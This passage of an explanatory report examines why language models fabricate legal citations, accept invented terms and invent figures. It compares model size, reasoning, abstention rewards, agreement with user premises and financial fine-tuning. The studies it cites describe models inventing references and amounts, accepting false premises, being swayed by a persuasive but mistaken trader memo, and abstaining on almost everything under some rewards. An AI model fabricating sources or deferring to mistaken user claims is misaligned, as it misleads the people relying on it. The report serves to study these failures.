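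The prompt also affected the failure rate. When Naser asked for recent work, 74.1% of the references failed the stricter test, compared with 55.0% when the prompt asked for foundational work. All ten models did worse on recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Training data probably contains fewer mentions of recent papers, just as it probably contains less text about Saudi law than about the GDPR.

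Both of those rates are higher than the overall average of about 42%, probably because other prompts told the models to choose five papers from a supplied list. Judging from the response counts, each model received about 600 of these prompts, which would produce roughly 3,000 references. GPT-5 mini gave only 3,555 references in all, so most of them probably came from the lists. For the eight models outside the GPT-5 family, the lists would account for 34% to 45% of references. GPT-5 mini's low rate may therefore reflect how rarely it cited from memory as much as how accurately it did so.

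Naser found no fabricated references in 3,030 responses to prompts that told the models not to cite anything. Naser also concludes from this that models fabricate references only because users ask for them, but the result mainly shows that the models followed instructions.

### Size and release date

Comparing models from one family removes some of the differences between developers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because a developer may also change the training data or the later training between sizes. Jung and Gonen tested five sizes of Qwen 3 and two of Llama 3 on their invented terms and names. The table shows their average results across questions about existence, meaning, date and place. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

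| Model | Invented terms accepted | Invented names accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | 15.3% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 7.2% | 19.3% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 4.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 9.6% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 22.3% | 21.0% |

Qwen improved steadily up to 14 billion parameters, but the largest version was about as bad with invented names as the smallest. The larger Llama model was also worse than the smaller one. Jung and Gonen don't identify the cause. These figures are consistent with *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 leading models on unanswerable questions and found that making models larger helped little.

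In Naser's audit, by contrast, the larger model did better in both pairs that differ in size. Newer models did not always do better.

| Change | Failed references, stricter rule | Failed references, looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout to the larger Maverick | 49.4% to 33.5% | 18.0% to 11.8% |
| GPT-5 nano to the larger GPT-5 mini | 23.3% to 11.4% | 17.8% to 9.3% |
| GPT-4o mini to the newer GPT-5 mini | 45.3% to 11.4% | 16.7% to 9.3% |
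| Claude Haiku 3.5 to the newer Haiku 4.5 | 48.8% to 56.8% | 19.2% to 22.8% |

The two studies may have reached different results on model size because they test different tasks. A larger model can store more real publications, which helps when a user wants references. Extra knowledge helps less with an invented term, because the model has nothing to recall and has to detect that the information is missing.

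Progress on US court citations has been similarly uneven. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The share of citations to nonexistent or misnamed cases fell from about 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Lesser-known cases, which are harder to cite correctly, don't explain the rise, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and had the lowest error rates.

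Google's Flash models improved on some tests and got worse on others. Accuracy on PARCEL rose from 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 97% with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, although the newer model had also helped write the test. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted fewer invented names than Gemini 2.5 Flash (20.5%, down from 30.0%) but more invented terms (22.3%, up from 16.3%).

Scores still differ widely among more recent models. In Demir's test of missing court holdings, Gemini 3.8 Flash caught almost twice as many as GPT-6 Luna.

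### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, and this training may make them less likely to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it reduced abstention by 24% on average, on questions that included false premises and outdated information. One possible reason is that developers often train reasoning by rewarding correct final answers, which gives the model no credit for recognizing that a question has no correct answer.

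Researchers can also test the effect of longer reasoning on an already trained model, without altering it. When Jung and Gonen raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning setting from low to medium, the share of invented terms it explained fell from 54.8% to 41.0%, and the share for which it gave a date of origin fell from 55.0% to 30.5%. However, these rates include only completed answers, and on the medium setting the model often reached its length limit before answering. If it tended to run out of space on terms it would have gotten wrong, the true improvement is smaller.

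Reasoning can also help with one kind of judgment and hurt another. *HalluWorld* (2026) compares two Claude models with reasoning on and off, using general rather than legal material. Reasoning reduced errors about what the supplied context stated from 2.8% to 1.1% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Opus 4.6. It increased errors about what would happen next from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. Errors on questions about uncertainty barely changed. If this pattern carries over to law, reasoning should help a model compare a quotation with the text of an article, but may do little to help it recognize that no article covers the point.

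Average scores can hide these opposite effects. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026), turning on reasoning corrected 12.3% of a small Qwen model's answers to general-knowledge questions but turned another 5.4% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose by about seven points.

Reasoning can also help one model and hurt another. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with questions about videos, reasoning improved one model's ability to abstain on unanswerable questions by 4 to 13 points but made another model pair worse at it. *TRAPSBench* attributes the difference to how developers trained the reasoning. These experiments show that reasoning can change detection, but knowing that a model reasons isn't enough to predict whether it will detect more.

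### Rewards for abstaining

There is stronger experimental evidence that rewards during training affect how often a model gives a false answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers to each question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In one version, a correct answer scored 1 and any other response, including "I don't know", scored −1. In the other, abstaining scored 0.

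What matters in this method is how an answer's score compares with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model responds to a question twice, once with a wrong answer and once by abstaining. If both responses score −1, neither has an advantage, so training favors neither. If the abstention scores 0 instead, the group average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The abstention then has an advantage of 1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1, so training makes abstention more likely.

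The table shows the average results on four sets of general-knowledge questions, which the models answered from memory.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before this training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, abstaining scores −1 | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, abstaining scores 0 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
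| Llama 3.1 8B, abstaining scores −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abstaining scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Both versions of each model started with the same knowledge, so the reward explains the large difference in wrong answers. On trap questions about a law, where abstaining counts as correct, the two versions of Qwen would probably score very differently even if neither had learned anything about that law.

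The extra abstentions mostly replaced wrong answers. Compared with the original Llama model, the version that could abstain without penalty had a wrong-answer rate 32.6 percentage points lower and a right-answer rate only 1.1 points lower. In a test where Llama could use retrieved passages, raising the reward for abstaining gradually reduced both rates. Llama gave wrong answers 26.9% of the time when abstaining scored −0.5, 19.4% when it scored 0, and 15.8% when it scored 0.5. The share of right answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% and then 50.5%.

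This kind of training can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that scoring abstentions at 0 can lead a model to abstain on almost everything early in training. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and the model stops learning from that question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining reduced errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

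None of this research used legal questions. It shows that rewards can produce differences as large as those between released models, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between models such as Gemini and GPT-OSS comes from rewards.

### Agreement with the user

Models may also differ in how readily they accept what a question assumes. Alrajeh's results on false pairings can't show this because the published rate combines all three models, but Jung and Gonen asked each model about the same invented terms in different ways. When asked whether a term exists, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-OSS-20B, on its low reasoning setting, each accepted only about 5% of the terms. When asked what the term means, which assumes that it exists, Qwen accepted 10.9%, about a fifth of GPT-OSS-20B's rate.

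That is experimental evidence that wording affects models differently, but it doesn't separate a tendency to agree from other causes. Qwen 2.5 may seem less prone to agree than it is, because it often abstains on real terms too.

The trading simulation described earlier comes closer to testing persuasion, because the models judged the same orders with and without the trader's explanation. Claude Fable's lead over GPT-6 Astra disappeared when the trader argued for the order, so a ranking based only on the rules and the account would poorly predict how the two models handle a persuasive but mistaken memo.

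### Fine-tuning on a specialist field

A company may expect a model with extra training in law or finance to be more careful in that field. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested this in finance with Mistral 7B, a small general model. They trained one version on 1,000 examples of financial writing, such as summaries of company earnings, and another on the same material plus 500 financial questions and answers and 2,000 calculations. They had the original and both trained versions summarize 240 financial texts, a third of them excerpts from real annual reports, and used software to look for amounts of money that were not in the source.

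| Model | All 240 texts | The 120 texts that contained no amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral 7B | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Trained on financial writing | 82.5% | 96.7% |
| Trained on writing, questions and calculations | 90.8% | 90.0% |

Each percentage is the share of summaries that the software flagged for at least one invented amount. Li and Liu found that most of the original model's apparent errors were amounts it had copied correctly but in a different format. The effect is even larger for texts with no amounts, where this problem can't occur because the model had nothing to copy.

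The trained models had apparently learned what a financial summary usually contains and included it even when the source did not. Of the summaries by the model trained only on writing, 97% contained the phrase "operating cash flow of USD" and 37% contained "USD 3.3 billion". When a text reported 142% growth in data center revenue and gave no amounts, this model wrote that the company had revenue of USD 1.3 billion and growth of 13%.

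Poor arithmetic doesn't explain these errors. A separate version trained only on calculations came within 1% of the right answer on 32% of test problems, while the original model never did. But adding calculations to the financial writing in the training data made the summaries slightly worse overall.

Li and Liu also trained a version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, the same number as in the mixed set, to check whether the amount of training was responsible. It invented amounts in 64.6% of its summaries, versus 90.8% for the mixed version. They conclude that the type of data mattered more than the amount. However, the comparison is weakened because the 3,500-example financial version often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for invented figures.

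The experiment shows that training on a field can cause fabrication, but it used one small model and mostly artificial training examples. A better training set might have caused less fabrication. The experiment also tested how the models write summaries, not whether they can detect a false figure in someone else's.

Comparisons of released specialist models with their general counterparts give mixed results. In Jung and Gonen's tests, the legal model SaulLM accepted more invented legal terms than the Mistral model it was built on. Among medical models, BioMistral accepted 76.0% of invented medical terms and its counterpart 66.8%, but MedGemma accepted 47.2% and its counterpart 90.1%. These pairs may differ in more than their specialist training, so they are weaker evidence of cause than Li and Liu's experiment.

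Whether the training examples include abstentions may explain some of the difference. Wei and colleagues also trained their two models on questions paired with correct answers, and wrong answers rose from 61.4% to 78.7% for Qwen and from 53.1% to 75.2% for Llama. In another version, they changed the training answer to "I don't know" for every question that the model had failed in all 256 attempts. Wrong answers then fell to 11.3% for Qwen and 33.5% for Llama, but right answers also fell, to 9.8% and 19.9%.

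Li and Liu's training examples also didn't show the model when to leave a figure out. To teach a legal model when not to cite a provision, developers could include training questions whose correct answer is that no provision applies, along with enough ordinary questions to keep the model from always giving that answer.
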